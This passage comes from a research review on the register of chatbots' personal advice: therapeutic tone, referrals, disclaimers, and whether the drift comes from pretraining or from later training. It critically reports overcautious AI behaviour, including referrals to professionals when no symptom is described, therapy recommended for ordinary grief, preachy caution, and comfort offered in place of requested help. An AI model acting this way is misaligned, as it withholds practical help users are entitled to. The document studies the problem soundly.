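| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Named the client's feelings | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots wrote more than three times as many words as the therapists, which may explain some of their extra suggestions and reassurance. Length can't explain why they asked for detail only half as often, since a longer message has more room for questions. This difference is serious in therapy because most of the therapists regarded their work as inquiry more than advice.

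The therapists liked the chatbots' empathy and validation, and one said that ChatGPT's opening sounded very similar to what therapists would say. But they found the longer replies robotic and textbook-like. "It's just so generic. I would never say that," one said of ChatGPT's suggestion to do something relaxing. Another compared Replika, a companion chatbot, to a trainee who hasn't yet learned to stop telling clients what to do.

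The therapists' complaint that chatbots give too much advice is compatible with the relationship forum's standards, by which chatbots are not directive enough. A chatbot tends to offer many general options without committing to any of them, which a therapist would consider a lot of advice but someone on the forum would not consider a decision.

The models sound more like text about therapy, such as a self-help article or a leaflet, than like clinicians. Such texts offer every reader the same reassurance, explain the condition and list what usually helps. A chatbot's answer often follows the same pattern, even though a chatbot could ask questions first. The resemblance doesn't prove that the models learned the habit from such texts. Another possible explanation is that people expect a chatbot, unlike a therapist, to give a complete answer at once.

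The replies to the suicidal client also fit this description. The therapists said they become directive when someone is in danger, and they worried that the chatbots gave firm advice about the girlfriend but tentative advice in the crisis. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number to call. Two scenarios and 17 therapists are weak support for a general claim, and the chatbots are more than two years old.

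### Referrals and disclaimers

More recent models write quite differently when the question seems to come from a clinician. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 19 cases three ways, as a clinician's notes, a relative's description and a hurried message from the patient. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

One case was binge-eating disorder, for which US regulators have approved a single drug, lisdexamfetamine. In response to open-ended requests for a recommendation, the models named the drug in 92 percent of answers to clinicians but 18 percent of answers to patients. They included a dose in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug to clinicians and in 4 of 265 to patients and relatives, whom they usually referred to a prescriber instead.

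This is close to institutional framing, since a professional is now supposed to act instead of the reader. It may also be right, since patients can't prescribe for themselves. The writer's role also isn't the only difference between the versions, because the clinicians' notes always named the disorder, while most of the other messages described only symptoms.

Across all the cases, models advised 95 percent of patients and relatives, and 66 percent of clinicians, to consult a professional. These figures are probably a little high, because the automatic judge found such advice in 85 percent of a test sample and human coders found it in 74 percent. Statements that the model was not a doctor, or not qualified to advise, appeared in 11 percent of answers overall, but the rate varied widely by model. Twenty-one of the 41 models included one in fewer than 2 percent of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus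 did so in 91 percent.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found disclaimers of this kind in 26.3 percent of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 but in 0.97 percent in 2025. The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, according to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*. A model can therefore drop the language that limits liability and still refer nearly everyone to a professional. Many refusals also end with a generic recommendation to seek professional help, according to *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for mental health support.

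But most of Flathers and colleagues' cases describe an illness, for which a friend might well recommend a doctor too. The two control cases are a better test of framing because they describe ordinary trouble: a stressful period, and grief three weeks after the death of a spouse. Asked an open question, the models listed an average of 1.6 treatments or other resources for the stress and 5.0 for the grief, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. When rating lists of options for the stress case, they put doing nothing first, or joint first, 93 percent of the time. This is good evidence that current models don't treat every trouble as a clinical one.

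They were less restrained about grief, recommending supportive psychotherapy in 54 percent of their answers to the open question and to a question about therapy. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated it 2.8 and no therapy 1.8, although the researchers had written the case as uncomplicated bereavement, which probably needed no treatment. The therapeutic answer to the letter about the brother is similar, since it recommends a grief counsellor.

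Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, tested how severe a symptom must be before models refer the user to a professional. They wrote 840 short remarks based on questionnaires for depression and anxiety, covering 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, and gave them to eight mostly small models. Referrals rose sharply between no symptom and a mild one, and less consistently after that. All eight models made a referral in response to "My energy levels have not changed much", a remark that describes no symptom.

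A member of the team with training in psychology also read 336 of the answers. On average, 23.5 percent suggested that the user might have a mental health condition, ranging from 7.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.2 percent for Gemma 3 12B. A suggested diagnosis changes the framing more than a referral does, because it redefines the problem. Still, a single sentence about energy levels gives a model little else to discuss, and the study can't show how the models would treat a long letter about a family. Context did affect how often the models made referrals. The rates fell by more than half for most models when Benson and colleagues told them to play a fictional character.

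User complaints suggest that therapeutic language also appears in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* reported complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant could be "overly cautious or preachy", and announced a replacement with fewer disclaimers and less moralising. 9to5Mac reported in March 2026 that the older model's tone could involve "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and that the update would cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." The complaints don't show how often this happened, but they describe the same fault as in the answer about rent, where the model used calming language with someone who may not have been upset. Developers can evidently adjust this tone from one release to the next, so measurements of it go out of date quickly.

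### The missing company memo

No published study appears to have measured how often models use the language of human resources or project management in advice about family and friends. The corporate part of the hypothesis is therefore largely untested, as is the institutional part outside questions of health.

The nearest evidence comes from *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people's real conversations with chatbots about emotional matters. Seven participants' chats contained dramatic, motivational language that reminded the researchers of self-help and advertising. One chatbot wrote, "The choice is simple: Either take control or stay stuck. Your move." This resembles sales copy, not a personnel department's memo, and seven participants' chats can't show how common such language is.

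Commercial content can also appear without commercial language. When Flathers and colleagues asked about apps for the stress case, 84 percent of answers recommended Headspace, a meditation app, compared with 6.5 percent when they asked an open question. Of the answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, 35 percent of those to patients gave the brand name Zoloft, compared with 17 percent of those to clinicians. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected marketing or plainer language for lay readers, who may know the drug only by its brand.

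Some features of the answers look managerial. One model's reply on the relationship forum had numbered headings, including "Reflect on Your Priorities" and "Open Communication", and one of the therapists objected that a good counsellor shouldn't hand out "action items". But self-help books are also full of numbered steps, and both counsellors and managers recommend open communication. Counting words such as "boundaries", "goals" and "communication" would therefore not distinguish corporate from therapeutic language.

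A proper test would need expressions that managers use and counsellors seldom do, such as "deliverables" or "touch base", and readers who judge whole answers without knowing who wrote them. It would also need questions with no medical content, such as "How do I split the rent?", where a referral would be hard to explain by the situation. A referral in an answer about panic attacks may simply be good advice.

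## Does the drift come from pretraining or from later training?

When a chatbot answers a question about rent with advice about boundaries, it could have picked up the habit at any stage of training. The hypothesis's fourth claim is that the habit comes from pretraining, and in particular from the share of each register in the pretraining text. Direct comparisons mostly point to later training, because base models usually write more like people than the chat models built from them. However, in most of these comparisons the model first receives a long sample of the right register, so the results reveal little about the register it uses when given only a question.

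### An answer as a mixture of registers

Both stages could affect the register, and some basic probability shows how. Suppose every answer belongs to one register *r*. The probability of a particular answer is then

*p*(answer | question) = sum over *r* of *p*(*r* | question) × *p*(answer | question, *r*)

Here *p*(*r* | question) is the register's weight, or how likely the model is to use that register for this question. The other term is the probability of the answer given the register. The equation describes only the model's output, not its inner workings. It also doesn't account for answers that mix registers, as real ones often do.

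A register's total share of the training text, *p*(*r*), does not appear in the equation. In a base model that has learned its training text well, the share matters only through the register's weight. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(*r* | question) = *p*(*r*) × *p*(question | *r*) ÷ *p*(question)

where *p*(question | *r*) is how common such a question is in texts of that register. Product pages make up more than a tenth of Wettig and colleagues' web corpus, but hardly any of them contain a letter about a silent brother, so their weight for that letter is close to zero. This is why a comparison of texts on the same topic is a better baseline than the web as a whole.

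A register's share of the pretraining data matters most when the question doesn't indicate which register to use. These invented figures give the probability that a model trained only on leaflets and forum threads would answer in the style of a leaflet.

| Wording of the question | Equal amounts of leaflet and forum text | Three times as much leaflet text |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both | 50% | 75% |
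| 60 times as common in forum threads | 1.6% | 4.8% |

Tripling the leaflet text adds 25 percentage points in the first case and about three in the second. The letter about the brother probably falls between the two. Its personal details suggest a forum thread, but its tidy sentences would also suit a sample question on a charity's website.

The probability of each register also changes as the model writes, because each word becomes part of the text the model is continuing. Suppose the opening "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is nine times as common in counselling language as in the alternatives. If the odds were even before that opening, the chance that the rest of the answer will sound like a counsellor rises from 50 to 90 percent. A small initial preference can therefore decide the register of a whole answer.

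Later training can change the weights directly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that training with a reward model approximates:

new probability = base model's probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets the trade-off between increasing reward and staying close to the base model. If the reward depended only on register, training would multiply each register's weight by a factor set by its reward and then rescale.

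Suppose a base model would answer the letter like a friend 80 percent of the time, like a counsellor 15 percent and like a public agency 5 percent. If training multiplies the counsellor's weight by 20 and leaves the others alone, the counsellor's share becomes 300 ÷ (80 + 300 + 5), or 78 percent. If the base model started at 90, 5 and 5 percent, the same training would raise the counsellor's share to only 51 percent. Because the effects of the two stages multiply, there is no single way to divide the drift between them. Researchers can still ask how much the model's answers would change if a developer altered one stage and kept the other fixed.

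Training can also change the framing without the register, for example by making a model that writes like a friend suggest counselling more often.

### Four explanations and what they predict

The fourth claim has at least three rivals, each with its own predictions.

| Explanation | Where drift should first appear | What should change it | Which questions it should affect most |
|---|---|---|---|
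| Shares of registers in pretraining | In the base model | A different pretraining mix | Those that leave the register open |
| Example answers written in one style | At supervised fine-tuning | Different example answers | Any that resemble the examples, including practical ones |
| Raters' preferences | At preference optimisation | Different raters, or a weaker push for reward | Those where candidate answers differ in tone |
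| Deliberate safety policy | Wherever the developer applies the policy | A change of policy | Those with a recognisable risk |

The predictions overlap because a company usually carries out a safety policy through example answers, instructions to raters or a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). A policy could also affect answers on topics it wasn't meant to cover. A rule about risky topics wouldn't explain therapeutic words in an answer about rent unless the model learned a cautious tone from answers about self-harm and then used it everywhere.

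Some of the evidence on advice looks like the result of policy. For example, the rate of medical disclaimers differed enormously between the models that Flathers and colleagues tested. Developers' pretraining mixes differ, but they contain a lot of the same web text, so the proportions of different text in the data are unlikely to explain such a gap.

### Chat models drift further than base models

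In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They told the models to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the results with what the human author had written next. Four of the models were chat models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two sizes of Llama 3), and the other two were the base versions of the Llama models.

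The chat models used present participial clauses, as in "he hung up, hoping she would call back", at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The base models were much closer to people on both features and in word choice. GPT-4o used *camaraderie* and *tapestry* more than 100 times as often as people did, and *tapestry* appeared in 23 percent of its texts. Larger models generally showed the same pattern as smaller ones.

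The base models did not write exactly like people, though. A simple classifier that added up the evidence from Biber's features distinguished their texts from human ones about 75 percent of the time, and a more flexible classifier did better. The base models also tended to repeat themselves, and one text contained the name Deborah 308 times.

Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning plays a central role in the style, which is not simply due to the choice of pretraining texts. This is evidence that data shares aren't the whole explanation. But their comparison counts everything Meta did to the Llama models after pretraining as instruction tuning, so it can't separate the effects of example answers, raters' preferences and safety policy.

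Milička and colleagues found much the same with 16 models and Biber's six dimensions. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall, with a shift about as small as the difference between the two halves of those texts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on Dimension 3, where most models became too explicit. Most models also moved toward the informational end of Dimension 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text-completion mode was an exception to the pattern. Although it is not a true base model, it did very well when it sampled words according to their probabilities, but it came second to last when it always took the most probable word.

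Neither study found a drift toward the passives common in institutional language. GPT-4o used passives that leave out who did something, such as "a referral was made", at about half the human rate. Most of the models in Milička's study likewise moved away from the abstract, impersonal end of Dimension 5. So later training may make prose denser, but it does not necessarily make it sound like a public agency's.

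*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares how base and chat models continue the same openings of essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, keeping only continuations within 20 percent of the human text's length. Pangram, the best detector tested, flagged 98.5 percent of the chat models' texts as machine-written but only 9.2 percent of the base models'. The gap may partly reflect the detector's training, since most machine text in circulation comes from chat models.

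*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), however, reports no statistically significant difference in how far base and chat models diverged from human style. It compared only four pairs of models, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and the two kinds of model could also diverge equally far in different directions. The result still suggests that the gap may depend on which features researchers count.

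*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs that older base models and newer chat models wrote for news stories. The newer models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary, apparently because they avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements. Leaflets tend to leave out specifics too. But the newer models also had different prompts and different pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence about what caused the difference.

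### What a long sample hides

Reinhart's and Milička's teams both conditioned models explicitly on about 500 words in the target register. In the mixture equation, a passage that long pushes the register's weight close to 1 in any model that follows its context, so even a base model with a strong bias toward leaflets could pass their tests.

These results show that later training makes models worse at following a sample of writing, but not what a base model would do with a two-line question. Testing that is difficult because a base model may not answer the question at all, and formatting the prompt to get an answer also signals which register to use.

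Milička and colleagues show how much such clues can matter. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with either a short instruction to continue the text or the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023. The texts produced with the ChatGPT prompt differed so much in style that a statistical grouping placed them with those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, away from GPT-3.5 Turbo's other texts. The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the text around the passage. The researchers also had to add an instruction after each passage in the ChatGPT version, which may explain part of the shift.

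System prompts are another possible source of drift, and developers can change them without any training. Van Nuenen's models received only the forum posts, so their answers may differ from those the same models would give inside a commercial app with its own system prompt.

The team's Czech results are at most weak evidence for the data-share explanation. The models had learned from far less Czech than English, and their Czech texts shifted much further from human ones. But the Czech analysis used different dimensions and texts, so the sizes of the shifts are not directly comparable. No base model in the study worked properly in Czech, so the most useful comparison, between base models and those with later training, was not possible in that language.

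### Following one model through its training

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can give the same requests to all the copies. Kou, Li and colleagues did this for 10 open model families in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026). They wrote 287 first-person requests in several versions, including standard, informal and formal English, and measured how much the replies changed with the wording. A score of 1 means replies to the informal and standard versions differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. Words copied from the request don't count.

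Preference optimisation made replies less responsive to informal language in all 10 model families. After this stage, OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model, scored 0.009 for adapting to informal requests and 0.141 for adapting to formal ones. A user who writes casually therefore gets much the same language as one who writes standard English, while a user who writes formally gets a somewhat more formal reply. This is the clearest evidence so far that preference optimisation can remove informal language from replies to ordinary requests.

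The size of the change depends on how the researchers presented requests to the base model. OLMo-2-7B's base version scored 0.413 for informal requests formatted as a chat, but only 0.023 in the main comparison across models. One of the study's automatic measures of formality also failed a check against human labels, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

Pretraining had an effect too. The base version of OLMo-2-7B already adapted more to British spelling and formal English than to low-prestige dialects, and that order remained after preference optimisation. Kou and colleagues conclude that later training reduces how much the model adapts to its users but does not create the order. The effects of the two stages combine much as they do in the mixture equation.

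A model that adapts to the user's register may not be choosing the right one, since a good counsellor may reply to a very informal message in calm standard English. Kou's team also measured language, not advice, so their results can't show whether the preference stage changes the remedy a model recommends.

Ariel and Laban (2026) come closer to answering that question in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. They looked for goal displacement, in which supportive language replaces the help the user asked for. They compared three versions of OLMo-2 on one group of 65 questions that combined distress with a hard constraint, as when someone frightened of eviction has already missed the deadline to appeal.

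| Version of OLMo-2 | Answers that comforted instead of helping |
|---|---|
| Base model | 52.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 52.3% |
| After preference optimisation | 13.8% |

The last two figures correspond to 34 and 9 of the 65 questions. The rate fell by almost three quarters at the preference stage, when it should have risen if raters' liking for comfort had pushed practical help out of the answers. Displacement also fell across all the questions with a constraint, with or without distress, from 26.9 percent in the base version of Qwen 2.5 to 6.9 percent in the chat version.

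This measures lost help rather than register, so an answer full of healing and self-compassion would pass if it also explained what to do about the missed deadline. A base model might also fail because it rambles instead of answering, so although the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model both score 52.3 percent, they may have different faults. Two language models scored the versions, and on a separate set of answers their displacement scores agreed only moderately with independent human raters' scores. But the drop at the preference stage is large enough that some scoring errors probably wouldn't erase it.

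Kou's results are compatible with Ariel and Laban's. Preference optimisation may make answers less like casual talk and more practical, which would make them more like a good how-to guide than a counselling session. If so, the therapeutic language in other chatbots' advice must come from something other than preference optimisation, or from preference data unlike OLMo-2's.

Results from open models may also not apply well to commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) tracked a writing habit in Mandarin that appeared 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in commercial models. In 12 open models from various stages of training, the rate ranged from 0 to 1.4 and was below 0.5 in 10 of them. Because most of the open models barely had the habit, following them through training could not explain why it appears in commercial models.

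### What raters reward

If preference optimisation can change register, the direction of the change should depend on what raters like. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers raters chose contained slightly more joy and love, and slightly less anger, than those they rejected. Sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence. This fits the idea that raters favour warmth, but the preference looks too weak to explain answers that always sound like a counsellor's.

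A weak preference can have a strong effect, however, if training optimizes strongly enough for reward. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose raters choose the warmer answer 55 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.22 to 1. Training multiplies the weight of warm answers by 1.22 when β is 1, and by 1.22 to the tenth power, or about 7.4, when β is 10. If 20 percent of answers were warm before training, a β of 10 would raise that share to 65 percent.

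Raters' preferences also differ between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three collections of human judgments. In two of them, people tended to favour politer answers and answers with more ethical considerations. The third comes from general chatbot arenas, where users vote between competing answers, and it showed no clear preference for either trait. Structured formatting was relevant to 71 percent of the arena comparisons but only 20 percent of those in PRISM, a collection about value-laden topics. A developer who relied on arena votes might therefore get a model that uses numbered headings, while one who relied on PRISM might get a model that shows more moral caution.

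Pretraining can also influence later training, because a reward model is usually a language model with further training. Christian and colleagues used reward models to score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same human judgments. The pretrained models differed in a similar way, with Gemma favoring words about relationships and Llama favoring words about individual achievement.

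The team then trained its own reward models with identical settings. The gap narrowed as they added data, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In an extra test with a third model family, Qwen, gaps remained even after that many. One-word answers are very different from advice, and the base models differ in much more than the registers they learned from. But the experiment shows that two developers could train reward models on the same ratings and end up rewarding different things.

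Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small models from scratch on different controlled mixtures of mathematical text, including sets of worked problems in recognisably different formats. They then trained all the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. In one case, 62 percent of the model's answers initially followed one format and 28 percent another. Within one pass through the training questions, the model had switched almost entirely to the rarer format, which gave more correct answers.

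When the researchers doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, the answers started from a similar split between formats, but this time that format came to dominate and accuracy fell. The share of each format in pretraining clearly affected the result, though the most common format did not always dominate. The outcome also varied with model size. Models with 150 million parameters tended to end up using computer code, while those with a billion tended to end up using ordinary language.

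*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that the same later training can generally have different results depending on what pretraining has made available. Training might work differently for advice than for mathematics, because advice has no answer key to favour an effective but uncommon register. Raters would have to recognise that a blunt reply was more useful, and they might prefer the pleasant one.

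### How easily a default changes

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, show that further training on a small number of texts can have a large effect. They trained four chat models further on 800 or 2,000 tweets and compared the models' tweets with 11,000 human tweets on controversial topics. Their measure runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means a feature is more common in the model's tweets, and 0 means no difference.

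| Feature | GPT-4o as released | GPT-4o after fine-tuning on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Verbs such as *think* and *feel* | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Nominalisations | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

After training, most of the differences nearly disappeared, though the model went from using too many hashtags to too few. The training cost between 3 cents and $26, depending on the model. Before training, GPT-4o used too many contractions and first-person pronouns when attempting a casual style, which is the opposite of sounding like a leaflet.

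If 2,000 tweets can replace a model's default style, the 13,000 example answers behind InstructGPT could plausibly have set one, though the tweet result doesn't prove that they did. It does show that the model could still write in another register after its earlier training. DeepSeek could too, when van Nuenen told it to write like a forum member. Both results suggest that later training mainly changes which register a model uses by default and leaves much of its ability to use the others intact.

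A few examples have less effect in a much larger dataset. Kou and colleagues repeated the preference training of a small OLMo-2 model, adding comparisons in which the better answer matched a user's dialect. Adding 20,000 of them, or 14 percent of the data, had no detectable effect on dialect features outside the added examples. Adding 60,000, or a third of the data, did have an effect, but the model then also used dialect with people who had written in standard English. A developer who wanted blunter advice might face a similar problem, since a few blunt examples could have little effect among thousands of gentle ones, while too many could make the chatbot blunt with everyone.

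### Can anyone trace the phrases?

Another approach is to search the training text for a chatbot's favourite phrases. Anand and colleagues did something similar, searching a large collection of public text from before 2023 for exact matches to human and model continuations. In all five kinds of writing, the human continuations had the longest matches on average, followed by the base models' and then the chat models'. The chat models therefore seem to have moved away from the common wording of the web. This is mild evidence that they don't merely repeat the web's most frequent phrases, but a model can reproduce a register without copying any sentences.

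No published study appears to have traced therapeutic language in advice to particular documents or training stages. OLMo-2 would be a good model to study first because its developers have released its training data. A researcher could count phrases such as "be gentle with yourself" in the pretraining text on personal problems, in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, and in the preferred and rejected answers. If the phrase were rare on web pages about grief but common in the example answers, supervised fine-tuning would be the most likely source. Confirming this would still require removing those answers and retraining the model.

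Pretraining and later training have also become harder to separate, because newer base models may have learned from the output of other language models. Milička and colleagues value davinci-002 because its pretraining text contained no such output. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of radioactive contamination. If a recent base model sounds like a counsellor, it may have learned the habit from chatbot answers on the web. A researcher comparing the stages would attribute the habit to pretraining, although it could have begun with the ratings used to train an older model.

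### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the fourth claim directly by pretraining the same model several times on different mixes of registers, giving every copy the same later training, and asking each one the same personal questions. Nobody appears to have done this. *Register Always Matters* trained models on separate registers but tested them on multiple-choice questions, and Zhao and colleagues varied the pretraining mix but studied only mathematics.

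The mixes would need equal amounts of text on each personal topic, such as family, money and grief, so that a copy trained on more leaflets was not also trained on more text about illness. The researchers could match the mixes using Wettig and colleagues' labels for topic and format. They would also have to remove as much chatbot output as they could, since it might add the same counselling tone to every mix.

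It would help to repeat the later training with two sets of example answers that give the same advice, one in therapeutic language and one in plain language. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies similar logic to cognitive biases by swapping instruction data between models. A trait that follows the instruction data probably comes from fine-tuning, while one that stays with the pretrained model probably comes from pretraining. For register, the copies might end up sounding like whichever answers they were trained on. Or the forum-heavy copies might remain blunter with both sets, which would mean the pretraining mix has a lasting effect.

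Each question should have two versions, one worded neutrally and one written like a forum post. If data shares cause the drift, the copies should differ more on the neutral version. A general preference for warmth among raters would not predict that pattern. Readers could then judge each answer's register and recommended remedy separately, without knowing which copy wrote it.

Cost is a serious obstacle. A very small model might not give coherent advice, and Zhao's results suggest that a finding at one size may not hold at another. Each combination would also need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. A cheaper version would continue pretraining copies of an existing open base model on different registers, though the original pretraining mix would still influence every copy.

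Finding no difference might be the most informative result. If the leaflet-heavy and forum-heavy copies gave the same advice after the same later training, the fourth claim would be false for that recipe, regardless of how many leaflets are on the web.

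## Do people want advice in this register, and does it help them?

Readers usually rate chatbots' advice above advice written by people, yet most say they would rather take their own problems to a person. It is less clear whether the advice helps them. In a large British trial, three quarters of participants reported following a chatbot's advice, but a few weeks later they felt no better than people who had chatted about hobbies. Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of register, because human and machine answers differ in many other ways.

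### High ratings, and a preference for people

In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues took 50 questions from ten advice columns, including Dear Abby and Miss Manners, and had GPT-4 answer them in June 2023. Each of 404 people read one question and compared the columnist's answer with GPT-4's, without being told which was which. Most thought GPT-4's answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

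ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long, averaging 281 words against 142. A second survey of 401 people therefore used answers of about equal length, and the result held. The published test statistics imply that about 73 percent of these readers thought ChatGPT's answer was better, 75 percent thought it was more balanced, and 69 percent thought it was more empathetic. ChatGPT's lead was smallest on empathy in both surveys, so sympathy alone does not explain readers' preference.

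Even so, 77 percent of respondents in the first survey and 85 percent in the second said they would want a human to answer a dilemma of their own. The researchers had not told them which answer came from the computer, and they could not reliably tell. Some of those who wanted a human had probably preferred the computer's answer without knowing it.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, found much the same with 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public site where licensed therapists reply to strangers. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the models' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The therapists also rated them as more professionally acceptable.

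Of the public raters, 76 percent would rather ask a human therapist and 9 percent preferred a model, but more than 40 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot for such questions. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend a model for general information, and 4 percent would recommend one for the kind of advice a client gets in therapy.

### What a rating can't show

These raters judged one-off answers to other people's problems. They couldn't reply that they had already tried a suggestion, and they didn't have to act on the advice. A gentle, even-handed paragraph may please a bystander more than it pleases someone who has to make a decision soon. Nobody followed the advice or reported the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly rated answer could still have more therapeutic value.

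The results also depend on the rating scale. Drawing on research into what makes therapy feel helpful, Wang's team asked whether each answer was "encouraging and supportive" and "respectful, accepting, and not judging". An answer in the therapeutic register should do well on those items almost by definition. "Ring him" might score well for clarity, but the team didn't ask whether the advice was likely to work.

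In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 161 people who work in fields such as teaching, counselling and human resources judge replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. These raters thought answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5 were likely to be more effective than the top-voted human replies. The models' lead grew when the researchers asked which advice would do the most good over several months. This makes it harder to dismiss the ratings as a taste for soothing language, though they are still guesses by people who won't be following the advice.

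A second experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the effects of length and polish from those of other qualities. A model made supposedly minimal edits to the top Reddit replies, with instructions to keep their voice and message. The edited replies ranked best overall, ahead of similarly edited GPT-4o answers, but their average length had almost tripled, from 113 words to 317. Another set of edits, based on suggestions from the first group of raters, left the replies at about 120 words, and these ranked last. Raters may have been rewarding thoroughness, polish or length, so a preference for a polished 300-word answer over a 100-word forum reply is poor evidence that people want a counsellor's tone.

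The results differ when people are asked directly about tone. Kumar's team had 148 undergraduates rank a chatbot described as a structured coach or counsellor, one described as a warm friend, and an ordinary chatbot for help with a personal problem. Only a minority chose the coach, whether they trusted AI a lot or a little. Students who trusted it more leaned towards the friend, and those who trusted it least preferred the ordinary chatbot. The students were reacting to short descriptions, not to actual advice. But some users do ask for a change of register. One participant in *Generative Confidants* asked a chatbot to "talk more conversationally", and others liked being called "mate" or "brother".

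### Advice followed, with no lasting benefit

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested what happens after people take a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about eight in nine of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest, as a comparison group, to discuss a hobby or interest. About 95 percent of all participants came back two to three weeks later.

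Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. People were not much more careful with serious problems. Of those who called their problem very severe, 62 percent still reported following the advice.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, this score was slightly lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group. The paper's abstract describes this difference as a temporary reduction, while its discussion describes it as a temporary lift from talking about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was no longer detectable. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened noticeably for about 6 to 8 percent of people, whatever they had talked about.

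Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it. But this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so people who act on advice may already be ready to change something.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot's advice was better or worse than a friend's, or than no advice. Overall well-being is also a crude measure of one conversation's effect. Someone who called a brother and made peace might not sleep any better three weeks later. A filter also removed replies flagged as harmful before participants saw them, a safeguard ordinary users don't have.

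The trial tested AI advice as a whole and did not vary register. The researchers varied how much the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete or general advice, and whether the model had the participant's personal details. The safety instructions drew partly on cognitive behavioural therapy, so they may have made the answers sound more like counselling, but the trial didn't measure that. These instructions had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice or how they felt later.

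With personal details, the share who followed the advice rose slightly, from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher, though no higher than in the hobby group. If anything, this suggests that the weakness of leaflet-like advice is its generality more than its tone.

### The same advice in another voice

A better test would keep the advice the same and change only the language. *Mind the Style* (2026) notes that relatively few chatbot studies have isolated tone this way, and its own experiment is about finding a route on a map. Three other studies are closer to advice, but each changes something besides register or uses a very different kind of problem.

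*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) compared four chatbot designs with identical health content among 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. One design was neutral, one described what other health workers usually do, one told stories from other health workers, and one used the formal voice of the health department. The workers liked the stories best, and often trusted them even when the advice was wrong. They liked the department's voice least, but its bureaucratic tone made them stop and check, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. The differences were larger when official guidance conflicted with local conditions.

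This counts against the assumption that replacing institutional language with peer language improves advice. The formal voice seems to have helped because the workers did not warm to it. However, the designs changed the apparent speaker as well as the register, and a health department carries authority in any register. The workers were also looking for guidance on other people's care, which differs from asking about one's own family.

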